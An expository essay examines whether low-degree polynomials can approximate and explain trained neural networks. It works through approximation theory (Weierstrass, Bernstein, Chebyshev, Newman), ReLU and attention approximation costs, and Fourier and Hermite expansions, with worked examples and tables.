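# Can low-degree polynomials approximate what neural networks learn, and what would that mean for explaining them?

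## The question: polynomials, learned functions and explanations

Approximating a neural network by a polynomial means finding a sum of products of the network's inputs that gives nearly the same answers as the network. One reason to do this, and the one that matters here, is to explain the network. A trained network may contain millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell from looking at them why the network gave a loan applicant a low score. But anyone who remembers school algebra can read a polynomial with a dozen terms. If a short polynomial could closely approximate each trained network, it might serve as a complete account of what that network had learned.

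### A small network and a polynomial that resembles it

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs one or more numbers. After training, its weights are fixed, so it computes one fixed function of its inputs, called the learned function. This function is distinct from the weights, because quite different sets of weights can compute the same function, and from the task, because networks make mistakes. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives an example from medical insurance costs, where a linear formula agreed closely with a network's predictions (0.9186 on the paper's agreement score) but still underperformed on the true costs. That need not matter to someone who only wants to explain the network. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, distinguishes fidelity, or faithfulness, to the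 model from accuracy on unseen data.

Here is a network small enough to write out. It has two inputs, x and y, each somewhere between 0 and 1, and one hidden unit that adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 whenever the result is negative:

f(x, y) = max(0, x + y − 1)

The output is 0 until the inputs add up to more than 1, and it reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1. And here is a polynomial in the same two inputs:

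q(x, y) = 0.133 − 0.6x − 0.6y + 0.5x² + 0.5y² + 1.2xy

It has six terms, each a coefficient times a product of variables (the constant counts as a term with no variables). A term's degree is the number of variables multiplied in it, counting repeats, so x has degree 1, x² and xy have degree 2, and x²y would have degree 3. The polynomial's degree is that of its highest-degree term, here 2. Only xy is an interaction, a joint effect of several inputs that is not the sum of their separate effects, because the effect of changing y depends on the value of x. A low-degree polynomial is one whose degree stays small and fixed, or grows very slowly, as the number of inputs grows.

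How close q is to f depends on the measure of error and on the inputs. Uniform error is the largest gap between the two functions on a stated domain. Mean-squared error is the average squared gap over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Whether a mean-squared error of 0.01 is small depends on how much f varies, so people usually divide the error by the variance of f and subtract the result from 1. This gives the variance explained, or R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average.

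Of all the quadratics, q has the smallest mean-squared error against f for inputs drawn evenly from the square. Compare it with the much simpler polynomial xy:

| Measure | xy | q |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error on the whole square | 0.25 | 0.133 |
| Mean-squared error on the whole square | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| R² on the whole square | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Uniform error on the four corners | 0 | 0.133 |

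At the corners of the square, where each input is 0 or 1, xy matches the network exactly and q does not. Over the whole square, q does better on every measure. Which quadratic better approximates f therefore depends on which inputs we count.

### What degree does to the reader

A quadratic in two inputs has at most six terms, but the number grows quickly with more inputs or a higher degree. A polynomial in n inputs has up to C(n + k − 1, k) terms of degree exactly k, the number of ways to pick k items out of n with repeats. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 pixels by 28, which gives 784 inputs and so 784 terms of degree one. There are 307,720 terms of degree exactly two, made up of 784 squares and 306,936 pairs of distinct pixels, and about 80.6 million of degree exactly three. Reading one coefficient a second without a break would take about thirteen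 minutes for the linear terms, three and a half days for the quadratic terms and two and a half years for the cubic terms.

A low-degree polynomial can still have many terms, so people who use polynomials to explain networks mostly take further steps to simplify them. Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt (2022), in *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, cap the number of terms as well as the degree, allowing a cubic in ten variables only ten of its 286 possible terms. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, fit quadratics to a digit classifier and use linear algebra to break the coefficients into patterns that they can display as images, rather than reading them one by one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, avoid the large number of terms by fitting a polynomial in one variable,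 the position along a straight line between two data points. Averaging over many such lines gives them the measure they want, of how far the network is from linear, but does not show which inputs interact.

### Surrogates and the languages they come from

A surrogate is a simpler function that people fit to a model and interpret in its place. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares surrogates for models that combine many decision trees, gives the usual justification that one can interpret the surrogate instead of the black box if the two are similar enough.

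Fitting a surrogate requires choices that are easy to leave unstated. For explanations of single predictions, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) identifies these as a class of interpretable functions, a measure of error and a distribution of inputs around the case being explained. The explanation is the function in that class with the smallest expected error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this scheme from inputs to queries, which can include what the network would do if someone forced an internal unit to take a certain value. A polynomial in the network's inputs has no units corresponding to the network's internal ones, so it gives no direct answer to such a query.

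An explanation language is the set of statements or functions from which an explanation may come. Examples include if-then rules, decision trees and polynomials of degree at most three. Attribution scores, which give each input a single number, belong with the linear functions. The expressiveness of a language is the range of functions it can describe to a given accuracy at a given size. Han and colleagues measure accuracy by the worst-case error of the best function in the language; when this error is large, the language is less expressive than the model. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) also consider size, asking whether a language can reach any desired accuracy without its complexity exceeding a fixed bound.

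How expressive a language is depends on the function it has to describe. A decision tree can represent the rule "output 1 if x is above 0.5, otherwise 0" with a single split, but no polynomial of any degree can approximate it with uniform error below 0.5, because the rule has a jump and polynomials are continuous. A polynomial can represent the function xy with one term, while a tree with a constant at each leaf needs more and more leaves as the tolerance shrinks. A more expressive language is not always better. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, a very flexible class may contain many explanations that fit equally well, and then the fit gives no reason to believe one over the rest.

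### Three claims that go by "universal"

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), describe it as machine learning folklore that polynomials are universal approximators, and that a model with all possible interactions among its inputs should therefore be powerful enough for anything. People use "universal" for claims of very different strength, and whether this helps with explanation depends on which claim is meant.

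The claim that polynomials can approximate a learned function can mean that some polynomial of some degree fits it. Weierstrass proved in 1885, as *Constructive Approximation under Carleman’s Condition* (2025) recounts, that polynomials come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on an interval. The degree needed depends on the function and the tolerance, and may be four or four million. Dubey and colleagues prove a similar result for their compressed polynomials, which also leaves the degree open.

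The claim can also mean that one fixed low degree suffices for everything networks learn. If that degree is three, for example, every learned function must be close to some cubic. This can't follow from a theorem about continuous functions in general, because a cubic in one variable turns at most twice and so can't closely approximate a curve with ten equal peaks. If the claim is true in this sense, the functions that networks learn must have some special property, which could come from the training procedure, the architecture or the data.

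It can also mean that someone can find the polynomial with a reasonable amount of computation, which is a separate matter from whether a good one exists. On MNIST, Belrose and Rigg's exact method for finding the best quadratic requires a table of how every term varies with every other. The table has 9.47 × 10¹⁰ entries, far more than fits on a high-end graphics card, and the time to solve the resulting equations grows as the sixth power of the number of inputs. They instead computed the coefficients as if each pixel were independent random noise, which makes almost every entry in the table zero, and then improved them step by step on more realistic samples. For the widest modern networks, they regard degree two as the highest that their exact method can feasibly reach. Conversely, a fitting procedure can be fast and always return a polynomial, even when every polynomial of that degree fits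 badly.

A forum post, *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, criticizes universality theorems because they don't address efficiency and don't distinguish neural networks from polynomials, or even from lookup tables. A lookup table can match any function exactly on any finite set of inputs, but few people would accept one as an explanation.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for low-degree polynomials as explanations runs as follows.

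1. The functions that trained networks compute are close to low-degree polynomials.
2. Someone with access to a network can find such a polynomial at reasonable cost.
3. The polynomial is accurate on the inputs that matter.
4. A polynomial that predicts what a model does explains the model.

Therefore, for every neural network, there is a low-degree polynomial that explains it, so we don't need a richer language for explanations.

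The closest published match for the whole argument is probably the case Marton and colleagues make for their method. They write that low-order polynomials can approximate a wide range of functions, that networks can learn them efficiently, and that a reader can take the influence of each variable and each interaction straight from the coefficients. They acknowledge that their method assumes a polynomial with few terms represents the network well enough, and they think this unsuitable for highly non-linear models such as image classifiers. Their own tests favored the assumption, because they trained the test networks on data from randomly generated cubics. The efficiency result they cite is also different from premise 1, because the fact that networks can learn polynomials does not entail that what they learn is usually close to a polynomial.

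Another reason for premise 1 comes from physics. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) note that the function giving a physical system's energy is often a low-order polynomial, partly because physicists can treat many phenomena as small departures from a simple case. If the functions that describe the world are often low-order polynomials, the functions that networks learn from it may be too. But even where the true function is exactly a low-order polynomial, they would not expect a trained network to reproduce it exactly, because data is limited and training often misses the best solution. Premise 1 is about the learned function, so evidence about the task supports it only indirectly.

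Working methods exist for premise 2, at least at modest sizes. Marton and colleagues trained a second network to take the weights of a first as input and output a polynomial. Once trained, the second network takes about 0.003 seconds for each network it converts. They tested it on functions of up to fifteen variables. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) works layer by layer through an already trained network, replacing each unit's non-linear step with a Taylor expansion (a polynomial that matches a function near one point) and combining the results. The method keeps the computation manageable by imposing constraints during training, so it is less help with existing networks that were trained without them.

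Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the measure can change from one page to the next. Marton and colleagues define their goal as a polynomial that is close to the network for every input, but they then minimise the average absolute gap over a sample of inputs, which can be small even when some gaps are large. In the little network above, q explains 98% of the variance over the square but makes its worst errors at two of the corners. The 98% doesn't measure the accuracy that matters if the corners are the only inputs that ever occur, or the only ones where an error would hurt someone.

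Some writers build premise 4 into their definitions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a black box on a region of inputs as a model of low complexity that approximates it there with high fidelity. Belrose and Rigg are nearly as direct, saying that a high R² for their polynomials "allows us to interpret" the network. Others would want an argument for the premise, and they could cite q as a reason for doubt. Its coefficients imply that if y is 0 and x rises slightly from 0, the output falls. The network's output does not change there, and it never falls anywhere on the square when an input rises. Polynomials were attractive because people could read their coefficients, which makes it harder to reply that q is only an approximation and that nobody should read its coefficients so literally.

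The premises also have to hold for the same degree. Dubey and colleagues treat degree as a choice for the practitioner, with low degrees easier to interpret and high degrees more accurate. A higher degree also means more terms to compute. The argument therefore needs a degree high enough to approximate the network on the inputs that matter and low enough that somebody can find the polynomial and read it. Finding that quadratics are readable and that polynomials of degree twenty are accurate would not be enough.

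## Universal approximation and the degree it requires

Premise 1, in its weakest reading, allows a polynomial of any degree. This version follows from Weierstrass's theorem and its extension to many inputs, because nearly every neural network in use computes a continuous function. But the degree required can be high. For a single unit of the most common kind, reducing the worst error by a factor of 100 requires a polynomial of 100 times the degree, and the number of terms grows much faster than the degree.

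### What Weierstrass and Stone proved

By Weierstrass's theorem, if a function f is continuous on a closed interval [a, b], then for every ε > 0 there is a polynomial p with |f(x) − p(x)| < ε at every x in the interval. This bounds the uniform error, but the theorem doesn't restrict the degree of p or its behavior outside the interval.

Polynomial approximation can fail if the domain is not closed and bounded. No polynomial stays close to 1/x across the interval 0 < x ≤ 1, because 1/x grows without limit near 0 and polynomials do not. No polynomial stays close to eˣ across the whole number line either, because eˣ eventually outgrows every polynomial.

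Marshall Stone extended the theorem to many inputs in 1937 and simplified the proof in 1948. His version concerns a family of continuous functions on a closed, bounded set of inputs in n dimensions. The family must contain the constants and be closed under addition, multiplication and rescaling. Such a family can approximate every continuous function on the set, with uniform error as small as desired, exactly when it separates points, meaning that for any two different inputs, some member of the family takes different values. Polynomials in n variables separate points because two different inputs differ in some coordinate, and each coordinate is itself a polynomial of degree one. So for any trained network with continuous parts, and any tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of the network's output on every image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1.

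Sergei Bernstein's proof of Weierstrass's theorem, from 1912, constructs the polynomial. Let the interval run from 0 to 1. Toss a coin d times, where the probability of heads is x, and call the number of heads K. Look up f at K/d and average over all the ways the tosses could fall:

B(x) = Σ f(K/d) · C(d, K) · x^K · (1 − x)^(d−K), with K running from 0 to d

For each outcome K, f(K/d) is a constant, so B is a polynomial in x of degree at most d. The fraction K/d has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/d, which is at most 1/(4d), so with many tosses it nearly always lands close to x. Because f is continuous on a closed interval, there is a single distance over which it changes little anywhere in the interval, so f(K/d) is nearly always close to f(x). The rare outcomes far from x hardly affect the average B(x), because f is bounded. So when d is large enough, B(x) is close to f(x) at every x at once.

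The proof also shows that the error shrinks at least at a certain rate as the degree d grows, but this rate is slow. According to *Dispatching to Parallel Servers* (2018), the error is at most 1.5 times the largest change in f over a distance of 1/√d. For a function whose slope never exceeds 1, this guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only once the degree reaches 22,500. Other polynomials are much more accurate, by an amount that depends on f.

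### Why no fixed degree is universal

On the interval from −1 to 1, no cubic approximates T(x) = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 better than the constant 0, which has a uniform error of 1. T takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 at five points from left to right. A cubic that stayed within less than 1 of T everywhere would have to be positive at the first of these points, negative at the second, and so on, so it would cross zero four times. A cubic can cross zero at most three times, so every cubic has a uniform error of at least 1.

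The same construction works at every degree, so raising the cap from three to thirty only changes the counterexample. For each k, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k + 1 swings between −1 and 1 so many times that no polynomial of degree k approximates it well.

Neural networks do not have this limit, and a theorem that Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993 explains why. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, which compute a weighted sum of terms σ(b·x + c). Here σ is the activation function, the fixed non-linear function that each unit applies, and b and c are weights. If σ is continuous, these networks can approximate every continuous function on closed, bounded sets if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

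If σ is a polynomial of degree k, each unit outputs a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs. Adding more units can't raise that degree, so the network can't approximate every continuous function. For the other direction, take a smooth σ and a single input x. Differentiating σ(bx + c) k times with respect to b, and then setting b to 0, gives xᵏ times a constant. A network can approximate that derivative with a few units whose weights differ slightly. When σ is not a polynomial, some choice of c makes the constant non-zero for each k, so the network can approximate every power of x, and therefore every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, so the network can too.

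Networks with a non-polynomial activation can come arbitrarily close to T, and no cubic can, so premise 1 is false if it means that every function a network can compute is close to a cubic. The claim is also false for any other fixed degree. Premise 1 therefore has to rely on special properties of trained networks or on a less strict measure of error.

### Smoothness sets the degree

Around the time of Bernstein's proof, Dunham Jackson showed that if f has k continuous derivatives, the best possible error with polynomials of degree d falls at least as fast as some constant times 1/dᵏ. Bernstein proved a converse, which is simplest for periodic functions approximated by sums of sines and cosines. If the error falls as fast as 1/d^(k+α), with α between 0 and 1, then f must have k derivatives, and the last of them can't change too abruptly. For ordinary polynomials on an interval, the converse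 holds away from the endpoints. Polynomials therefore can't converge quickly to a function with a corner, however they are chosen. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee any particular rate, because however slowly a sequence of errors shrinks to zero, some continuous function has best errors that shrink no faster.

Analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, are at the other end. The error of the best polynomial approximation falls geometrically with the degree d, like 1/ρᵈ for some ρ above 1. The value of ρ depends on how far the function extends into the complex plane before it reaches a singularity. For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), an S-shaped activation with weight w, the nearest singularities are at a distance π/w from the real line, which gives ρ = π/w + √(1 + π²/w²). When w is 1, ρ is about 6.4. When w is 10, ρ is about 1.36, so a steeper sigmoid needs a polynomial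 of much higher degree for the same accuracy, even though the function is still smooth.

| Function on [−1, 1] | Degree for uniform error 0.01 | Degree for uniform error 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, weight 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sigmoid, weight 10 | about 12 | just under 30 |
| ReLU | about 14 | about 1,400 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | none | none |

At 1% accuracy the steep sigmoid and the ReLU look alike. They part company when someone asks for more.

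### The ReLU in detail

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the activation max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. It equals (x + |x|)/2. Since x is already a polynomial, approximating the ReLU with polynomials is the same problem as approximating |x|, with half the error.

In 1898, Lebesgue proved Weierstrass's theorem by approximating |x| with polynomials, as *Spectacularly large expansion coefficients in Müntz's theorem* (2022) recounts. He approximated a continuous curve by a chain of straight segments, wrote the chain as a sum of shifted copies of |x|, and replaced each copy with a polynomial. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer also computes a chain of straight segments, and Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, traces the earliest proof that ReLU networks can fit continuous functions back to Lebesgue.

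In 1908 de la Vallée-Poussin asked for the best polynomial approximation to |x| on [−1, 1], according to *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (2020). Bernstein showed that the best error multiplied by the degree d converges to a constant as d grows. *Extremal Polynomials and Entire Functions of Exponential Type* (2018) gives the constant as 0.2801694990…. The best error is therefore about 0.28/d for |x| and about 0.14/d for the ReLU. Approximating the ReLU to within 0.01 requires a degree of about 14, and to within 0.0001 a degree of about 1,400.

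These figures come from a limit, but Bernstein also proved that the error for |x| exceeds roughly 1/(9.66(d − 1)) at every even degree d. That bound alone rules out an error of 0.0001 for the ReLU at any degree up to 500. These are worst-case errors. When the error is averaged over Gaussian inputs, the ReLU looks much closer to a low-degree polynomial.

The small network max(0, x + y − 1) is a ReLU applied to the sum x + y − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 as x and y run from 0 to 1. The same rates therefore apply to it. The quadratic q, which had the smallest mean-squared error, had a uniform error of 0.133. The smallest uniform error that any quadratic can reach is 1/16, or 0.0625, and this one reaches it:

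(x + y)(x + y − 1)/2 + 1/16

Like q, it falls in places where the network's output is flat.

Higher degrees reduce the error but do nothing for the reader. A standard way to get a nearly optimal polynomial is to write the function as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials and cut the sum off. For the ReLU at degree 14 the result is approximately

0.021 + 0.5x + 2.38x² − 14.3x⁴ + 57.0x⁶ − 128x⁸ + 159x¹⁰ − 103x¹² + 26.7x¹⁴

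The polynomial's worst error is 0.021, about twice the best possible at that degree. The function it approximates is flat up to 0 and then has slope 1. This shape isn't apparent from the coefficients, which are large, alternate in sign and nearly cancel. The coefficient of 159 on the tenth power of x reflects the form of Chebyshev polynomials and doesn't measure how important that power is to the unit.

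### Dividing one polynomial by another

A rational function is one polynomial divided by another, and its degree is the larger of their two degrees. As the degree grows, the error in approximating |x| shrinks much faster with rational functions than with polynomials. In 1964 Donald Newman found rational functions of degree r whose error against |x| on [−1, 1] is at most 1.5 · exp(−√r).

His construction starts from a polynomial N, the product of the factors x + exp(−i/√r) for i from 1 to r − 1. All its zeros are negative, and they crowd together near 0. For positive x, N(−x) is tiny next to N(x), except when x is so close to 0 that |x| hardly matters. The ratio

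(N(x) − N(−x)) / (N(x) + N(−x))

is therefore close to 1 when x is positive, and by symmetry close to −1 when x is negative. Multiplying it by x gives nearly |x|. By Newman's bound, degree 19 is enough to bring the ReLU's error below 0.01, which is no improvement on polynomials. But degree 80 is enough for 0.0001, where polynomials need about 1,400.

Telgarsky converted whole ReLU networks into rational functions by replacing each ReLU with a Newman approximation and combining the result into a single fraction. He showed that the errors stay under control from layer to layer when the weights are suitably bounded. For a network of fixed size, the degree grows only as a power of log(1/ε), though it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. He also proved that, conversely, small ReLU networks can approximate rational functions. ReLU networks can approximate polynomials efficiently too,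 but a polynomial needs a degree of order 1/ε to approximate even one ReLU. He argues that this is because a ReLU switches between two polynomials, 0 and x, and polynomials, unlike rational functions, cannot switch this way. *Rational neural networks* (2020) improved on the conversion by leaving the low-degree rational functions nested inside one another, which reduces the required size to order log(log(1/ε)).

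So if the only aim were to mimic ReLU networks accurately with a classical formula, rational functions would be a better choice than polynomials. But they are harder to use as explanations. Polynomials are attractive because each term adds its own amount to the output, regardless of the other terms. In a rational function, changing any term in the denominator rescales the whole numerator, so the terms don't make separate contributions to the output.

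### The number of terms with many inputs

A polynomial of degree at most d in n inputs can have up to C(n + d, d) terms. The next table combines this count with the degrees needed to approximate the ReLU.

| Inputs | Terms at degree 2 | Terms at degree 14 (error 0.01) | Terms at degree 1,400 (error 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 982,101 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,961,256 | about 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 784 | 308,505 | about 4 × 10²⁹ | about 10⁶¹⁷ |

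These errors assume that the weighted sum inside the unit ranges from −1 to 1. If it ranges from −R to R, the error is R times as large at the same degree. R can easily be large for a unit that adds up hundreds of pixels with sizeable weights, and keeping the error within a fixed absolute tolerance then requires a higher degree.

The last row describes a single ReLU unit with 784 inputs, which its 785 weights specify exactly. The polynomial is enormous only because it is written out term by term. Computing the weighted sum first and then applying a degree-14 polynomial to it takes only the 785 weights and nine more coefficients. But this is nearly the same as describing the unit itself, with the ReLU replaced by something harder to picture. It is no longer the short list of inputs and interactions that was the reason for using polynomials.

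### The exponential inside attention

Networks have other non-linear parts besides activations. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a step called attention to combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words). The network computes three lists of h numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. The score between tokens i and j is the inner product of i's query and j's key. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) divides this inner product by h. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values, with weights proportional to exp(score). With N tokens there are N² scores, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation.

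The exponential is analytic everywhere, so low-degree polynomials approximate it well as long as the scores stay in a short range. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, its Taylor series cut off at degree 5 is within 1% of the true value. If they lie between −10 and 10, the same accuracy requires degree 37, because the polynomial must also match the tiny values near e^(−10). When no query or key entry exceeds B in size, no score exceeds B², so bounding the entries also bounds the degree needed for a given accuracy.

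A polynomial saves time because it separates queries from keys. For h = 2, the square of the inner product q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ expands to q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂², and each term is a function of the query times a function of the key. An algorithm can therefore sum the key parts, multiplied by the values, once over all N tokens and then combine the totals with each query, without computing the N² scores. The exponential itself has no such finite split. *Poly-attention* (2026) calls this the polynomial method and applies it to forms of attention that compare three or more tokens at a time.

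As *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* (2024) restates the result, the algorithm runs in time N^(1+o(1)), barely more than proportional to N, with error smaller than a fixed power of 1/N, when h is at most of order log N and B grows more slowly than √(log N). The theorem describes growth rates, but the number of terms is large at practical sizes. With h = 64, a common size, and degree 5, there are about 11.2 million terms, more than the number of tokens in almost any text that people give a model. The attention weights also have to add up to 1, so the output is one polynomial divided by another. This is again a rational function, so the result does not provide a polynomial explanation of attention.

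Alman and Song also proved a lower bound. Assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), no algorithm can reach an error of 1/poly(N) in truly subquadratic time, meaning time N^(2−c) for some fixed c above 0, once entries may be as large as a constant times √(log N). SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula whose clauses each contain at most k variables. Under SETH, the time needed to solve k-SAT with n variables gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows.

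SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently gave algorithms that solve k-SAT in time 2^(o(n)) for every fixed k. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes these results, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation".

The algorithm in Alman and Song's paper doesn't depend on SETH, so it still stands. Their lower bound still follows from SETH, but SETH is false, so the bound no longer gives any reason to think that fast attention with larger entries is impossible. The same is true of a stronger bound in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), which also assumed SETH and was published a month before the refutation. It ruled out fast algorithms with any worst-case guarantee better than a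 trivial one, for entries of the same size, whereas Alman and Song had ruled out only extremely accurate ones.

Losing the proof does not provide a fast algorithm, and there is still some evidence that attention is hard. It comes from the orthogonal vectors problem, the problem of deciding whether two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. SETH implied that this takes nearly N² steps, but that could be true even if SETH is false. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to speed the problem up, and that the conjecture that it is hard remains open. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, use that conjecture to derive a near-quadratic lower bound for attention when h grows without limit, however slowly. But their reduction allows inputs as large as a power of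 N, far above the threshold in Alman and Song's theorem.

Attention can be computed in truly subquadratic time even when the entries are large, as long as h is fixed. Huang and Chen give an algorithm whose running time depends only weakly on the size of the entries and, for h of 2 or 3, is nearly linear in N. They subtract the largest score in each row, which leaves the output unchanged, and ignore tokens whose scores fall far below it, because their weights are negligible. In two dimensions, the base case for higher dimensions, they then use polynomials on the narrow band of scores that remains. The polynomials can have low degree because they only have to be accurate on this band, and the algorithm finds the band by taking a maximum, which is not a polynomial operation.

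Alman and Song's algorithm is limited in practice by its bound on the entries. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that this bound rarely holds in modern language models.

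## Low-degree approximation on average over inputs

Low-degree polynomials can approximate many functions well in mean-squared error even when they can't in uniform error. For example, a quadratic explains about 97% of the ReLU's variance when the inputs are Gaussian. Mean-squared error is also easier to work with, because a single method gives the best polynomial of every degree and its exact error.

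### The Fourier expansion

Suppose every input is a bit, with its two values coded as +1 and −1. The square of a bit is then always 1, so no term needs the same variable twice, and n bits give only 2ⁿ different products: the constant 1, then x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ and so on. The Fourier expansion writes a function f as a weighted sum of these products:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

Here S runs over all sets of inputs, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, and f̂(S) is a coefficient. Every function of n bits has exactly one such expansion.

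Multiplying two different products leaves at least one unpaired bit, so the result averages to 0 over uniformly random bits, while the square of any product is always 1. It follows that each coefficient is an average, f̂(S) = E[f(x) · χ_S(x)], and that the average of f² equals the sum of all the squared coefficients, which is Parseval's identity. *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lecture notes by Rothvoss (2025), proves both results.

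Let p be any polynomial of degree at most d. Parseval's identity, applied to f − p, shows that the mean-squared error is the sum of (f̂(S) − p̂(S))² over sets of size at most d, plus the sum of f̂(S)² over larger sets. The second sum does not depend on p, and the first is zero when p has the same coefficients as f on sets of size at most d. So the best polynomial of degree at most d is the Fourier expansion of f cut off after degree d, and its error is the weight of f above degree d.

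The small network max(0, x + y − 1) provides an example. At the corners of the square it equals xy. With a = 2x − 1 and b = 2y − 1, which are +1 or −1 at the corners, the expansion is

xy = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4

The best linear approximation is (1 + a + b)/4. Its mean squared error is 1/16 and the function's variance is 3/16, so it explains two thirds of the variance. Recoding the bits changes the coefficients but never the degree. In the original coding, the same function has no linear terms.

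This also helps with premise 2. Someone who can run a network but not look inside it can estimate a coefficient by averaging f(x) · χ_S(x) over random inputs. For outputs between −1 and 1, about 74,000 random inputs are enough to estimate one coefficient to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many input variables the network has. The low-degree algorithm, which *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces to Linial, Mansour and Nisan, estimates all the coefficients up to some degree this way. It takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many coefficients to estimate.

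### OR is hard everywhere and easy on average

The OR of n bits is 0 if all are 0, and 1 otherwise. Nisan and Szegedy showed in 1992 that a polynomial needs degree of order √n to be within 1/3 of OR on every input.

To see why, take such a polynomial and average it over all orderings of the inputs. OR ignores order, so the average is still within 1/3 of OR, and the average depends only on k, the number of ones. Minsky and Papert showed that it can be rewritten as a polynomial r(k) in one variable without raising the degree. At k = 0, r is at most 1/3, and at k = 1 it is at least 2/3, so its slope reaches at least 1/3 somewhere in between. At every whole number from 0 to n, r also stays between −1/3 and 4/3. A polynomial that stays within these bounds at so many points can be that steep only if its degree is high, and the theorem that Rothvoss uses gives a degree of at least √(n/6). For 784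 inputs, that means degree 12 or more. Suitably rescaled Chebyshev polynomials achieve the approximation with degree of order √n.

On uniformly random bits, the constant 1 is a nearly perfect approximation. It is wrong on one input in 2ⁿ, which for n = 20 is less than one in a million.

The constant still has an R² of 0, because R² compares the error with the variance and OR hardly varies. Low-degree polynomials do little better. OR's non-constant Fourier coefficients all have the same size, so the share of the variance that a polynomial explains is the share of the non-constant terms it includes. With 20 bits, 210 of the 1,048,575 non-constant terms have degree one or two, and they explain 0.02% of the variance. A polynomial needs degree 10 to explain half of it. So a low-degree polynomial can approximate OR with a small mean-squared error while explaining almost none of its variance. Mean-squared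 error could also miss special behavior that a network shows only on a rare input.

### The ReLU under a Gaussian

The Hermite expansion does the same job for Gaussian inputs. For a single input z, it writes f as a sum of multiples of the Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Under a standard Gaussian, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to 0, and the square of the degree-k polynomial averages to k!. If c_k is the average of f(z) times the degree-k polynomial, the weight of f at degree k is c_k²/k!. Cutting the expansion off at degree d again gives the best approximation of that degree. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to predict a random network's average output without running it on any inputs.

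For the ReLU, the numbers c₀ to c₄ are 1/√(2π), 1/2, 1/√(2π), 0 and −1/√(2π). The average of the squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The linear term has weight 0.25, which is 73.3% of the variance. The quadratic term adds 0.080 and brings the total to 96.7%. The cubic term adds nothing, and the quartic term brings the total to 98.6%.

These percentages depend on where the ReLU's corner lies relative to the inputs. The last column of the table is for max(0, z − 2), a unit with a bias of −2 that is active on only 2.3% of inputs.

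| Degree | Variance explained, max(0, z) | Variance explained, max(0, z − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 88.0% |

The corner still makes high accuracy expensive. Explaining 99% of the variance of the plain ReLU takes degree 6, and 99.9% takes degree 26.

A polynomial with a lower average error can also be less accurate far from zero. The best quadratic approximation to the ReLU is roughly 0.20 + 0.5z + 0.20z², and the best quartic is 0.15 + 0.5z + 0.30z² − 0.017z⁴. At z = 5, where the ReLU outputs 5, the quadratic gives 7.7 and the quartic gives −0.26. These errors have little effect on the average because a standard Gaussian falls beyond ±5 less than once in a million draws.

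The figures for the plain ReLU also apply to a unit with many independent Gaussian inputs and no bias, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. For a network that adds up many such units, the figures depend on the signs of the output weights. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer and positive output weights. The complexity of its learning algorithm depends on how quickly the activation's Hermite weight falls off with degree.

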